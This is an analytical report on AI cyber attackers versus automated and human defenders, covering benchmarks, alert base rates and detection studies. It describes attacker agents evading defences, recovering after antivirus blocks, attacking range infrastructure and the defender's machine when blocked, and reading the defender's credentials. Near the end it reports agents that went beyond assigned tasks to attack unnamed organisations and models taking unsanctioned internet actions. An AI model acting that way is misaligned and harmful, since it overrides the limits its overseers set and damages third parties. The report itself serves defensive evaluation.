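A warning may not describe the next attack very well, either. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 attacks by AI models on the same vulnerable system. GPT-4o-mini, an older, small OpenAI model, used 98 different strategies in 100 runs, so defenders looking for an exact repeat of an earlier attack would probably have missed most of its attacks. The paper suggests that defenders might do better to look for the transition from one phase of an attack to the next.

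A common blind spot instead makes a campaign less likely to succeed anywhere, but much more damaging when it does. In the extreme case, all 50 companies use the same security product. There is a 5.8% chance that the product misses the attack, and then all 50 attempts succeed. Otherwise none do. The chance of at least one success is therefore only 5.8%, but the average number of victims is still about three.

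Ordinary differences between companies matter far less than whether the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. If 25 of the 50 companies were impossible to break into and the other 25 each had an 11.6% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one success would still be 95%. Even a measure of correlation doesn't fully describe how attempts succeed or fail together. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* constructs two cases with the same average success rate, 10%, and the same correlation between any two attempts. In one, the chance of at least one success approaches 100% as the attempts continue. In the other, it never exceeds 53%, because 47% of the time the attack can't work at all.

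### Speed in real intrusions

CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint protection, reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they entered to another. The fastest took 27 seconds. CrowdStrike calls this period "breakout time" and says attackers were 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes.

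Breakout is an early step, so these times aren't comparable with the 15.4 hours GPT-6.2 Astra took to complete its whole task on Zero Energy. The average also probably understates how long intruders generally take, because it only includes those who reached a second system, and defenders are more likely to stop slow intruders before they get that far. It covers only criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, not espionage.

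AI attackers can also act quickly. In the 400-run study, about 30 seconds passed between the first scan of the target and the first attempt to exploit it. According to the paper, this interval may differ with other software, networks or model speeds.

Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a hacking contest between 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. The best AI-assisted teams were several times faster than the best human teams, but across all the teams that solved challenges, those with AI were slightly slower. According to the contest report, response times planned around human attackers will be too slow for AI-assisted ones. That seems right for the best teams, but not every AI attacker is fast.

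Detection usually takes far longer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median "dwell time" of 14 days in the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, up from 11 days the year before. Dwell time is how long an intruder is in the network before the victim finds out, so it excludes the time needed to respond. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who stay hidden for long periods, often on devices at the edge of the network that lack the usual monitoring.

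A typical Mandiant case went unnoticed for fourteen days, which is about 22 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy and 8 times as long as GPT-6 Astra's. If the models had gone unnoticed for that long, both would have had time to finish. But an agent working without a break might set off many more alerts per hour than a human intruder, and defenders might notice it much sooner.

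Mandiant's cases aren't typical of intrusions in general, and it isn't obvious whether their median is too short or too long. They exclude intrusions that nobody has discovered, which shortens the median, but also those that victims caught quickly and handled alone, which lengthens it. In 52% of the cases, up from 43% in 2024, the organisation found the first evidence itself. In the rest, it heard from someone outside, who may have been the attacker demanding a ransom.

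The exponential assumption also fits these cases badly. An exponential distribution with a median of 14 days would put only about one case in 400 beyond 122 days. But 122 days was the median for espionage, and for cases of North Korean workers who had got IT jobs under false identities. Some intruders using BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days. No single $M$ suits both a noisy criminal and a careful spy, and a long attack isn't necessarily likely to fail.

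Published figures for time to containment are much scarcer. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017), a paper on the economics of the same race, found 258 incidents with a recorded containment time in data that used VERIS, a common format for describing breaches. The average was 10.45 days, which must exclude one incident recorded as taking ten years, since that incident alone would have added 14 days to the average. Defenders contained 22% of the incidents within a day, whereas an exponential distribution with the same average would give 9%.

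VERIS counts containment time from the first compromise, so it should never be shorter than the time to discovery, but in many of the recorded incidents it is. The paper suggests that people may have entered the time from discovery to containment instead, in which case the true totals are longer. As recorded, about 78% of the incidents lasted more than a day, longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. The data is nearly ten years old, though, and incidents recorded in this much detail are unlikely to be a random sample.

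## How far does an AI attacker's success fall when a defender is added?

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* compared attacks with and without defenders on four simulated networks. The attacker's success fell to zero, fell somewhat or didn't change, depending on the network and the defender.

### The same attacker on the same networks

The attacker in all of these comparisons was an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had come second on The Last Ones in April. The defenders were also agents, running either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. The defenders could read logs, change passwords and firewall rules, stop suspicious programs and isolate machines.

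Two of the networks came from MHBench, an open-source platform. They had 6 and 30 hosts, with a flag on each, and the attacker had an hour to collect them. The researchers tried three ways of placing the defenders:

- One defender on a single machine at a chokepoint, where the attacker seemed likely to pass.
- A separate defender on every machine, with no coordination between them.
- A central manager, meaning one defender with full control of all the machines.

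The other two were professional training ranges from the company CYBER RANGES. The first simulates a technology company with about 20 hosts. The second, a military exercise, simulates a healthcare provider and a government agency with about 15 hosts between them. On both, the defenders had access to every machine, there was no fixed time limit, and the researchers counted the hosts that the attacker fully controlled.

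| Network and defence | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts, chokepoint | 6 of 6 flags | 4 | 4 |
| 6 hosts, every machine or central manager | 6 of 6 flags | 0 | 0 |
| 30 hosts, chokepoint (three positions tried) | 20 of 30 flags | 18, 20 and 21 | 18, 20 and 20 |
| 30 hosts, every machine or central manager | 20 of 30 flags | 0 | 0 |
| Enterprise range | 6 and 11 of 13 hosts, in two sessions | 6 | 11 |
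| Military range | 3 to 16 hosts, in four sessions | 0 | 0 |

On both MHBench networks, the attacker captured no flags when the defenders covered every machine. The paper describes this as a fall from 100% to 0%, but the attacker had captured only 67% of the flags on the larger network without a defender. The central manager did as well as the separate defenders and was usually cheaper, at $1.31 to $6.41 in model fees per run, compared with $63 for thirty separate Opus defenders.

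A single defender at a chokepoint achieved much less. On the 6-host network, it secured one of two web servers with the same weakness, and the attacker used the other. The 30-host network had ten such servers, so securing one made little difference. In another position, the defender guarded a database that the attacker never reached even without a defender. In one defended run, the attacker captured 21 flags, one more than without a defender, so the results vary a little by chance.

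On the enterprise range, the attacker took over 11 hosts in 4 hours and 11 minutes without a defender. Against the Opus defender, it took over 6, or 45% fewer, in a session that lasted 12 hours and 9 minutes. The attacker still gained control of the company's Windows accounts. The defender had changed the account passwords but left the default passwords on its own monitoring tools, and the attacker used those to recover the new account passwords.

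According to the paper, the defender tripled the time the attacker needed, but that figure probably exaggerates the delay. The attacker had stolen the password data for all the Windows accounts about four and a half hours into the defended session, and most of the extra time came after that.

The alias2-mini defender on this range detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while the Opus defender took about two hours. The paper calls this ten times faster, but those figures give a factor of six. Despite detecting the attacker early, the alias2-mini defender never changed the passwords, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker still took over 11 hosts in 4 hours and 45 minutes, much as it had with no defender. Even without the lockout, the defender would probably have lost, because the attacker had stolen the account data after 1 hour and 44 minutes.

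According to the paper's summary, defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%. The 55% comes from the enterprise range, where the attacker took 6 hosts instead of 11. But these figures leave out the chokepoint runs, in which the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, and the alias2-mini defender's failure on the enterprise range.

### Hardening, outages and response

These results don't show how much detection and response contributed, because the defenders also hardened the machines. On MHBench, they finished their initial hardening within 15 minutes, while the attacker needed at least 22 minutes to capture its first flag when there was no defender. The defenders may therefore have closed the attacker's routes before there was much to detect.

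The defenders may also have blocked legitimate users. On the 30-host network, their firewall rules made every server unreachable. The researchers had told them to keep services running but didn't score whether they did. At least some of the attacker's fall from 20 flags to zero may therefore reflect an outage that no real company would accept.

The best example of a successful response comes from the military range, where the Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker kept trying for about six more hours without taking over any hosts.

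However, the attacker also compromised no hosts in the alias2-mini run on the military range, even though the defender never detected the attack. That defender was monitoring the wrong part of the network and had put its blocking rules on its own machine, where they did nothing to protect the network. The paper credits the result mainly to security the range already had, such as strong passwords and limits on repeated logins. Since the attacker failed even against an ineffective defender, it is unclear whether the Opus defender's response protected the range or the existing security would have been enough without it.

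Separating the two effects would have required at least one more condition, in which a defender hardens the network and then leaves before the attack.

### One run per condition

The paper reports only one run for each defended condition, and its undefended sessions varied a lot. On the enterprise range, the attacker took over 6 hosts in one undefended session and 11 in the other. The paper compares the Opus defender's result with the 11-host session. A comparison with the 6-host session would have shown no difference in the number of hosts lost. Some workstations crashed during the 6-host session, so it may not be a fair baseline, but two sessions are too few to establish a better one.

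The military comparison has a different problem. The attacker had far more time without a defender. It needed about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take over 16 hosts, at least one of which was outside the 15 that the researchers had planned to include. In its first undefended session, which lasted 4 hours and 10 minutes, it took over only 3. The defended alias2-mini run lasted 4 hours and 39 minutes, so over a similar time the fall is from 3 hosts to 0, not from 16 to 0. The researchers ended both defended runs because the attacker had stopped making progress. More time in the same session might not have helped it, but new sessions might have, since the undefended attacker also had poor sessions before it succeeded.

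The MHBench result is firmer. Across the two networks and the two defender models, the attacker captured no flags in any of the eight runs in which defenders covered every machine. An attacker with a 31% chance of capturing at least one flag in each run would fail in all eight only about 5% of the time. The effect was therefore probably large, whatever caused it.

The defenders had advantages that a company may not have. On the two professional ranges, they started 30 minutes before the attacker, with administrator passwords and a description of the network. The researchers also told them that an attack was coming, whereas the typical victim in Mandiant's cases took 14 days to discover the intruder. The attacker was also noisy, despite instructions to be stealthy. The paper acknowledges that this probably overstates how well the defenders would detect a quieter attacker.

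Some of the attacker's behaviour reflected how the test was set up more than how good the security was. When defenders blocked it, it sometimes attacked the computers that ran the range, or the defender's machine, until the researchers put these off limits. In one experiment, it found the defender's instructions, which included administrator passwords, on a computer that both agents were using. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. Without that change, a setup mistake could have let the attacker beat a good defender.

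All nine authors work for either CYBER RANGES or Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, though the paper declares no competing interests. The paper reports alias2-mini's failures in detail, so there's no particular reason to think the authors hid bad results. But its conclusion that models like alias2-mini can be competent defenders seems generous. The model matched Opus 4.6 on MHBench, where hardening was enough, and on a military range that was already secure. On the enterprise range, where the defender had to make better decisions, the model made no measurable difference.

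### Five imitated threat groups

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, reports 20 more experiments on the same two professional ranges. The attacker was again Opus 4.6, but it was told to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. Each imitation faced each of two defenders, Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, once on each range. The defender again had a 30-minute head start, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

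The study has no undefended runs of its own, so it can't measure what adding a defender does. It does show how much the choice of defender matters. On the enterprise range, the attacker took over these numbers of hosts:

| Group imitated | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|
| APT28 (Russia) | 6 | 12 |
| APT29 (Russia) | 3 | 6 |
| APT41 (China) | 4 | 11 |
| APT44 (Russia) | 2 | 10 |
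| Lazarus Group (North Korea) | 8 | 10 |
| Average | 4.6 | 9.8 |

The Opus defender lost fewer hosts than the other defender in all five comparisons. If the two were equally good, there would be about a 6% chance of one of them coming out ahead in all five. On the military range, the attacker took over no hosts in nine of the ten runs. In the other run it took over two, after the defender's session had ended.

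The number of hosts lost is a better guide to the damage than the wins and losses that Balassone and colleagues report, in which the attacker always won on the enterprise range and never won on the military one. For example, they counted it as a win for the attacker when the Opus defender confined the APT44 imitator to two firewalls on the enterprise range, but as a marginal success for the defence when the attacker took over two hosts on the military range.

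They conclude that the layout of the network decided the outcome. The military range strictly separated its parts, while an intruder could move around the enterprise range fairly easily. This is plausible, but the enterprise range also had default and reused passwords, whereas many of the military range's passwords were strong. With only two ranges, we can't tell whether the layout or the passwords mattered more.

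Time to detection did not predict the result well. The quickest detection on the enterprise range came after about 8 minutes, in a run where the attacker went on to compromise 12 hosts. Detection may still have helped the better defender, Opus, which lost 8 hosts in the one enterprise run where it never detected the attacker and an average of 3.75 in the other four. The alias2-mini defender lost an average of 10.5 hosts without detection and 9.3 with it. Five runs per defender are far too few to be sure, but the figures are consistent with detection helping only defenders that then do something useful.

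Balassone and colleagues found that the most effective defensive action was changing preset passwords before the attack began. In the two runs where the Opus defender lost only two or three hosts, it had changed the Windows account passwords in advance. Because this is hardening, the study also suggests that much of a defender's benefit comes before there is an attacker to detect. The evidence is only suggestive, because the defenders chose whether to change passwords, and those that did may also have done other things better.

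A bad defender can also make the network less secure. One left a readable password in a temporary file, and the attacker found and used it. Another caused five incidents by hardening too aggressively. In 8 of the 10 enterprise runs, the attacker took over the software the defender used to manage its machines and gained a trusted way to run commands on them.

### Attack-and-defence contests

In an attack-and-defence CTF, two teams get identical vulnerable machines, and each has to protect its own while breaking into the other's. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches of 15 minutes each. Every team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4, a much older model than today's.

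The defending agents fixed at least one weakness in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents gained access 28.3% of the time. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when success also required keeping their services fully available, and to 15.2% when it also required that nobody broke in. In 14 of the 25 cases where a defender fixed something, its machine didn't stay fully available. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* left this kind of disruption out of its scores.

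Once availability counted, Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence, but their data don't establish the near parity they describe. The attackers' rate was 4.3 percentage points higher than the defenders', with a 95% confidence interval from 13.6 points in the defenders' favour to 22.3 points in the attackers' favour. The two rates also come from different tasks, and fixing a weakness may be easier or harder than exploiting one.

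Every team in these matches had a defender, so there is no baseline without one. In a rough comparison based on the published results, attackers broke in 8 out of 25 times (32%) against opponents who fixed a weakness and 5 out of 21 times (24%) against opponents who didn't. There is no sign that fixing a weakness kept the attackers out. The defenders may have fixed the wrong weakness, or fixed the right one too late. An obvious weakness may also be easier for both sides to find.

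### Blocking without a responder

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of blocking. It tests whether agents can keep their access to a system after breaking in, and compares the same agents on the same 128 tasks with the system's built-in security controls on and off. Nobody responded to the attacks in either case.

With the controls on, the agents' success rates fell by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. Every agent lost at least half of its original success rate, because the smallest drop was as large as the highest remaining rate. That is a large effect for software that nobody was monitoring. The agents had three attempts at each task, so repetition alone did not often get them past the controls.

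According to the paper, this happened because agents often mistook a security refusal for an ordinary error and got stuck in trial and error. If so, the effect could shrink as models get better at recognizing what has stopped them.

### Defenders of different strengths

*ZERO-APT* (2026) tested four automated attack systems in five scenarios against three levels of defence. It ran each combination 20 times, for 1,200 runs in total, so its results depend much less on luck than those from the single runs in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*.

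The attackers succeeded less often as the defender got better at detecting them. Against the system the researchers designed, the defender's true-positive rate, roughly the share of real attack activity it recognised, rose from 3.3% at the weakest level to 31.4% and then 49.1%. The false-positive rate was 47.8% for the weakest defender and 3.8% and 2.7% for the other two. The drop in attacker success therefore seems to come from real detection rather than from a defender interfering with everything.

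The gaps between the researchers' own system and the other three attackers widened as the defender improved. One of those three ran the same script each time. The defender quickly learned to recognise it, so that attacker succeeded in only 20 of 100 runs against the middle level of defence. Two attackers with similar scores on a weakly defended network may therefore score very differently on a well-defended one.

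### Why there is no standard discount

Evaluators can't account for a missing defender by subtracting a fixed percentage from the result of an offence-only test, because the effect of adding a defender varies too much. On the enterprise range, Opus 4.6 took over 11 hosts in its better undefended session. When Opus 4.6 was also the defender, it took over between 2 and 8, a drop of 27% to 82%. Against alias2-mini, it took over between 6 and 12, which ranges from a 45% drop to a 9% rise. All of these figures come from one network and one attacking model, though the attacker's instructions differed between runs.

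Anyone using these papers to estimate how much a defender lowers an attacker's success should also be careful about which paper they take the figure from. *Synthetic APTs* says that the defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reduced attackers' success *by* 0–55%, but *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reported a reduction *to* 0–55%, which means the defenders removed at least 45% of the attackers' success.

A discount could also go out of date quickly. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* argues that defended ranges will stay difficult because attackers and defenders benefit from the same improvements in AI. However, its own results suggest that skill at attacking and skill at defending are only loosely related. On MHBench, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but matched Opus 4.6 as a defender. Evaluators can also upgrade both sides of a test on the same day, but a company doesn't get a better defender whenever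 criminals get a better model.

None of the defenders in these experiments was a human security team, and the university staff in the ARTEMIS trial let the agent continue. A human team would probably react more slowly than an AI defender that expects an attack at any minute, but it might be less likely to lock itself out or take every server offline. Results with AI defenders could therefore overstate or understate what a human team would achieve.

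## Does an alert during a test mean the attack would have been stopped?

An alert only means that software has matched recorded activity to a pattern it treats as suspicious. To stop the attack, a person or program still has to judge that the alert is real and act before the attacker finishes. A test that records alerts but allows no response covers only the first step.

### From a log entry to a response

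In the bakery example, the intruder uses the accountant's login to open four hundred folders at two in the morning. The file server has to log this activity and send the log where the security software can read it. Companies often have gaps in this logging, such as the unmonitored devices where intruders stayed hidden in Mandiant's cases.

Then a detection rule has to trigger an alert. The bakery's software might flag any account that opens far more folders than usual. If it has no such rule, the entry stays in the log with millions of others.

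Someone then has to judge the alert. The accountant might be finishing the annual accounts, or a backup program might be running under her name, and one record is rarely enough to tell. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web server that logs a request for the system's password file and a code meaning "success". This shows that a suspicious request arrived, but not that the server ran the command or sent anything back. To find out, the analyst needs the machine's audit log and a record of the network traffic.

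Finally, someone has to take the right action. The analyst needs the authority to disconnect a machine, even in the middle of the night, or has to wake someone who has it. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, early detection didn't help the alias2-mini defender, which never changed the stolen passwords. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, made a related point in August 2026, after AI models under test had taken unsanctioned actions on the internet. He said that relying on detection alone after an incident "will not be enough", and called for real-time oversight and clear response plans. He was talking about how people develop and use AI, but the same applies to a company network.

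Suppose the bakery logs 90% of the intruder's actions and a rule fires for 80% of those. An analyst identifies 30% of the resulting alerts as an attack, and the team acts in time on 70% of those. Then 72% of the intruder's actions set off an alert, but only 15% lead to a response that could stop the attack. The detection chance $d$ in the earlier calculations is the 15%, whereas a test that counts alerts measures the 72%. If the actions are independent, an intruder can take five of them without triggering such a response 44% of the time. Using the alert rate as $d$ would give 0.2% instead.

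### Why most alerts are false

Judging alerts is hard partly because malicious activity is rare. Suppose a company's systems record one million events a day, of which 10 are malicious, and a detector flags 90% of the malicious events and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would produce 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones each day, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would point to malicious events.

More generally, if there are $m$ malicious and $h$ harmless events, and the detector flags a share $t$ of the malicious ones and a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the share of alerts that are real is

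$$\frac{tm}{tm+fh}$$

Because $h$ is so much larger than $m$, the result depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on how many attacks the detector catches. The table shows the effect of changing each part of the example.

| Setting | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company above | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| A detector that catches every malicious event | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
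| A detector with 100 times fewer false alarms | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| The original detector on a range with 1,000 harmless events a day | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The last row describes a test network with no ordinary users. The detector is no better than before, but it has hardly anything to flag by mistake. Someone monitoring the range would see ten alerts, nine of them real, and would probably recognise the attack at once. At the company, the alerts from the same attack would be mixed into a list of a thousand. Zero Energy had no real users, so even a complete count of its endpoint protection alerts wouldn't reliably show how visible the attack would have been in a working company.

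A false-positive rate that looks low in a research paper can be too high in practice. The best defender in *ZERO-APT* had a false-positive rate of 2.7%. If it judged each of the company's million daily events, it would produce about 27,000 false alerts and five true ones a day.

A thousand alerts a day is too many for a small team. At five minutes each, they would take 84 hours a day to review. Three analysts working eight hours each could review 288 of them, or 29%. If they picked alerts at random, they would still have a 95% chance of looking at at least one of the nine true ones. But if they recognise a true alert only one time in five, because it looks so much like the others, their chance of noticing the attack that day is about 41%. If the attacker had set off two alerts rather than nine, it would be 11%. The number of alerts an attack sets off therefore matters, though less than it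 would if someone read them all carefully.

Some organisations are exploring software that responds without waiting for a human, for example by blocking traffic or withdrawing access. This saves time, but if the company's software acted on every alert, it would interrupt about 1,000 legitimate activities a day. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, an online summary of a joint NCSC and AISI blog post from spring 2026, warns that a wrong response can do more harm than the attack itself. Companies therefore have good reason to let software act only on the alerts they trust most.

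Alerts from honeypots are among the most trustworthy. A company might get only a few a month, so an analyst could look into all of them. One honeypot alert in a test may therefore be better evidence than a hundred alerts about unusual logins that a real team would have noticed the attack.

### Alerts from an agent with no reason to be quiet

An agent that is not penalized for setting off alerts may repeat a failed action 300 times. If someone had isolated its machine after the first alert, the other 299 attempts would not have happened. The alerts in such a run may therefore overstate how visible the agent would be if detection had consequences.

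The lack of ordinary users also makes an agent look easier to catch, so the two errors add up rather than cancel out.

The success rate from the same run probably overstates how often the agent would succeed against defenders. If the agent had to be quiet, it might fail, or it might take longer and give defenders more time to contain it. With a penalty for alerts, the same agent might succeed less often and also set off fewer alerts, so the two results together don't show that it would succeed but be noticed.

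Some of the noise seems to come from a lack of skill rather than a lack of incentive. The attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* was noisy even though the researchers had told it to be stealthy. Agents in the *AgentCyberRange* networks with a reacting defender have to balance exploration against stealth, and the paper reports that they still struggle to operate with discipline and stealth. But a lack of incentive may still contribute, because an agent may take little care to avoid a defender it has no information about, and an instruction to be stealthy is a weaker incentive than the prospect of losing access.

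The timing of the first serious alert is probably more informative than the total number of alerts, because it determines how long defenders have to respond. They have far more time if an agent sets off one serious alert in its first hour and then works for another fourteen than if it sets off two hundred in its last minute.

### What AISI's own monitoring detected

AISI has also tested how visible AI agents are to its own defences. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several models to attack a staging copy (a separate version for trying out changes) of their research platform. The copy had the same detection systems and defences as the live platform, but no live users or real data.

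The attacker started with the access of an ordinary researcher and tried to reach other people's data or steal credentials. AISI ran the models both as autonomous agents and under a security researcher who controlled them and approved each action. In both setups, the models found a previously unknown weakness that let an ordinary user reach other users' work. Exploiting it took five steps, which AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. One model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens.

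Of AISI's two monitoring systems, the basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. The more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and has a sensor on each machine, correctly flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour as anomalous. It picked up repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

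The number of alerts depends on the monitoring product as well as on the agent. AISI might have concluded that the agents were undetectable if it had used only the basic system, or that they were easy to spot if it had used only the advanced one. A company that relies on basic alerting could therefore have an agent on its network without receiving any warning.

The exercise is less informative about whether a team would have stopped the attack. AISI doesn't report whether the advanced system flagged any of the five steps of the successful attack, how soon its alerts came, or whether they would have stood out from the day's other alerts. Unexpected traffic is easier to notice on a staging system than on a live platform where researchers run experiments all day. The agents also had no particular reason to avoid detection, so the advanced system might have caught less of a more careful attacker's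 activity.

### Are AI attackers still easy to notice?

In spring 2026, the official British view was that AI attacks produced noticeable security alerts and were relatively easy to detect where monitoring was effective. This is how *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* summarises a joint blog post by AISI and the NCSC, which AISI announced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. The summary gives no alert counts, so it's hard to tell how many alerts the agents set off, and it's also unclear what "effective" monitoring means.

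The post covered seven models released before March 2026, the best of which was Claude Opus 4.6. It described detectability as one of several current weaknesses, along with losing track of long operations and lacking specialist knowledge, and warned that none of them was permanent. By December, when AISI published the Zero Energy results, the weaknesses that had kept earlier models from finishing long attacks had clearly shrunk.

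There is less evidence that models have become better at hiding. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% in Irregular's evasion exercises, only one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Between the same two models, the average success rate on Irregular's long scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, and the number of *FrontierCyber* challenges solved from 34 to 86 out of 226. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 short exercises at least once. The two it never solved must both have been evasion exercises, since it averaged 100% in the other two categories.

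This is reasonably good evidence that evasion did not improve as quickly as attacking did, at least between these two models. But 52% is an average over a set of exercises, not the chance of escaping notice at each step of an attack. If each step had a 52% chance of going unnoticed, an attacker would get through all 32 steps of The Last Ones unnoticed less than once in a billion attempts.

The results of *AgentCyberRange* also suggest that agents are better at getting past defensive software than at staying unnoticed. Four of its eight networks require agents to evade defences. Agents sometimes recovered after antivirus software stopped them, so a block in a test doesn't necessarily end the attack. Real defenders might still have acted on the honeypot alerts and log warnings that the agents left behind. The paper reports overall success rates on the network tasks, which ranged from 5.7% to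 31.7% across the six systems, but no separate score for getting past host defences.

This is consistent with Peter Haigh's view in December that attacks like those on Zero Energy would be detectable, and with his advice to organisations, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, to monitor their networks continuously.

The spring statement probably still holds for well-monitored networks, but there is little evidence for it. Nobody has published alert counts for the newest models on a realistic network, and a more capable model could set off fewer alerts because it makes fewer failed attempts. The statement never applied to organisations with poor monitoring, as shown by AISI's basic alerting system, which raised no alerts.

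### How well AI systems investigate

Defenders could also use AI to judge alerts. If a program could investigate a thousand alerts a day cheaply and accurately, false alarms would matter much less. How close AI systems come to this depends greatly on how much help the test gives them.

*CyberSOCEval* (2025) tests two skills that analysts need. In one part, a model answers questions about the behaviour of malicious software, using the output of a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs the software and records what it does. In the other, it answers questions about reports on attackers and their tactics. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), both parts are multiple-choice and are scored in two ways. The strict score gives credit only if the model picks all the correct options and no others. The lenient score divides the number of correct options the model picked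 by the number of options that were correct, picked or both. If A and C are correct and the model picks A, C and D, it gets zero on the strict score and two-thirds on the lenient one.

*CyberSOCEval* gives the model a list of possible answers, which real alerts don't come with. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting insiders who misuse their access, criticises this format because the model doesn't have to extract evidence from raw logs. In its own test, the model reads 51 days of simulated records, seven days at a time, with no options to choose from. *CyberSOCEval* also starts after somebody has decided that a file or a report deserves attention, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can pick the nine true alerts out of a thousand.

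*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested AI agents on a fuller investigation, using a public competition from Splunk, which makes software for searching logs. The agents had to search a fictional company's records after a ransomware attack and the defacement of its website, and answer 31 questions about what had happened. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

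These scores overstate investigative skill because the competition dates from 2017 and its answers are public. Kassianik and colleagues tested this by removing the logs and all other tools. Opus 4.8 still scored 50.0% from the questions alone, and 74.8% when it also had the official answers to earlier questions, which the agents in the main test had for 23 of the 31 questions. Access to the logs therefore added only 19 points. Fable 5 scored 19.9% with the earlier answers but no logs, so access to the logs added almost 69 points. Fable 5's 88.4% in the main test is much better evidence of investigative skill than Opus 4.8's higher score, although a model that is less willing to guess would also do badly without the logs.

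Opus 4.8's investigations cost less than a dollar per question in model fees and paid searches. If an alert took as much work as one of these questions, investigating all 1,009 alerts in the earlier example would cost less than $1,000 a day, compared with 84 hours of analysts' time.

A larger budget seemed to help attackers more than defenders, but not consistently. DeepSeek v4 Flash rose from 76.1% to 86.4% on a set of CTFs when its budget went from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt. Doubling its budget on the investigations, from $2.10 to $4.20, raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. But GPT-5.5 gained more on the investigations (6.9 points) than on the CTFs (2.6 points) when allowed to spend more than $0.80, and Opus 4.8 was already too close to the maximum score on the investigations to gain much.

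Agents do far worse when nobody tells them what to look for. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to identify the malicious events, with no questions or hints to guide them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of them on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every attacker tactic. Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none.

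Some press coverage makes the result look better than it was. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged "46% success", close to the pass mark of 50%. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* explains that 0.46 was a separate "coverage" score and that the model found only 4.49% of the malicious events. The 3.8% figure comes from a later revision of the paper.

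The paper is a study by Simbian, which sells an automated security operations platform. Its chief executive, Kumar, told MSSP Alert that models need a "harness" around them to keep organisations secure. *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*, published by SecurityInfoWatch, reports that in an earlier Simbian benchmark, models working inside the company's product completed 61% to 67% of alert investigation tasks. Both results support the case for buying the product, but the two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show that the product caused the improvement.

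The 3.8% may also understate how useful the models would be in practice. A defender doesn't need to find every malicious event, since one correct flag can be enough to start an investigation. But a low score on these logs is worrying, because the answer key comes from rules written in Sigma, a public format for describing suspicious log entries. Conventional software could presumably flag many of the same events without AI, though it would flag harmless ones too.

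The gap between roughly 90% with guidance and 4% without is too large to come only from differences in the models or logs. An agent asked which computer the ransomware infected already knows that there was an attack and what kind it was. An agent given an alert has a lead but can't be sure of either, so judging alerts is probably harder than the guided test and easier than the unguided one.

Even after recognising an attack, a defender has to work out how far it has gone. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 216 sets of log evidence from simulated attacks. The models had to decide whether each set showed an attack in preparation, an attack under way, an attack that had already had an effect, or too little to tell. The best model was right 44.44% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the correct answers rested on flawed reasoning.

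The models had advantages over a real analyst, since Wang and colleagues had already selected the relevant records and linked them across three kinds of log. But some mistakes matter much less than others. A defender who thinks an attack is still under way when it has already had an effect would probably isolate the machine anyway, while one who mistakes a successful attack for preparation might only block an address and leave the intruder inside.

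## Who noticed when AI agents broke into real organisations?

The best evidence about how real organisations cope with AI attackers comes from actual intrusions. Many targets learned about the attack from someone else. Hugging Face noticed without being told, but responded too late to prevent a serious breach.

People directed some of the intrusions in the table. In the others, an agent went beyond the task an AI company or institute had given it and attacked an organisation nobody had told it to attack.

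| Intrusion | Directed by | Began | Who noticed first | Time to notice | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage using Claude | People | By September 2025 | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic banned the accounts |
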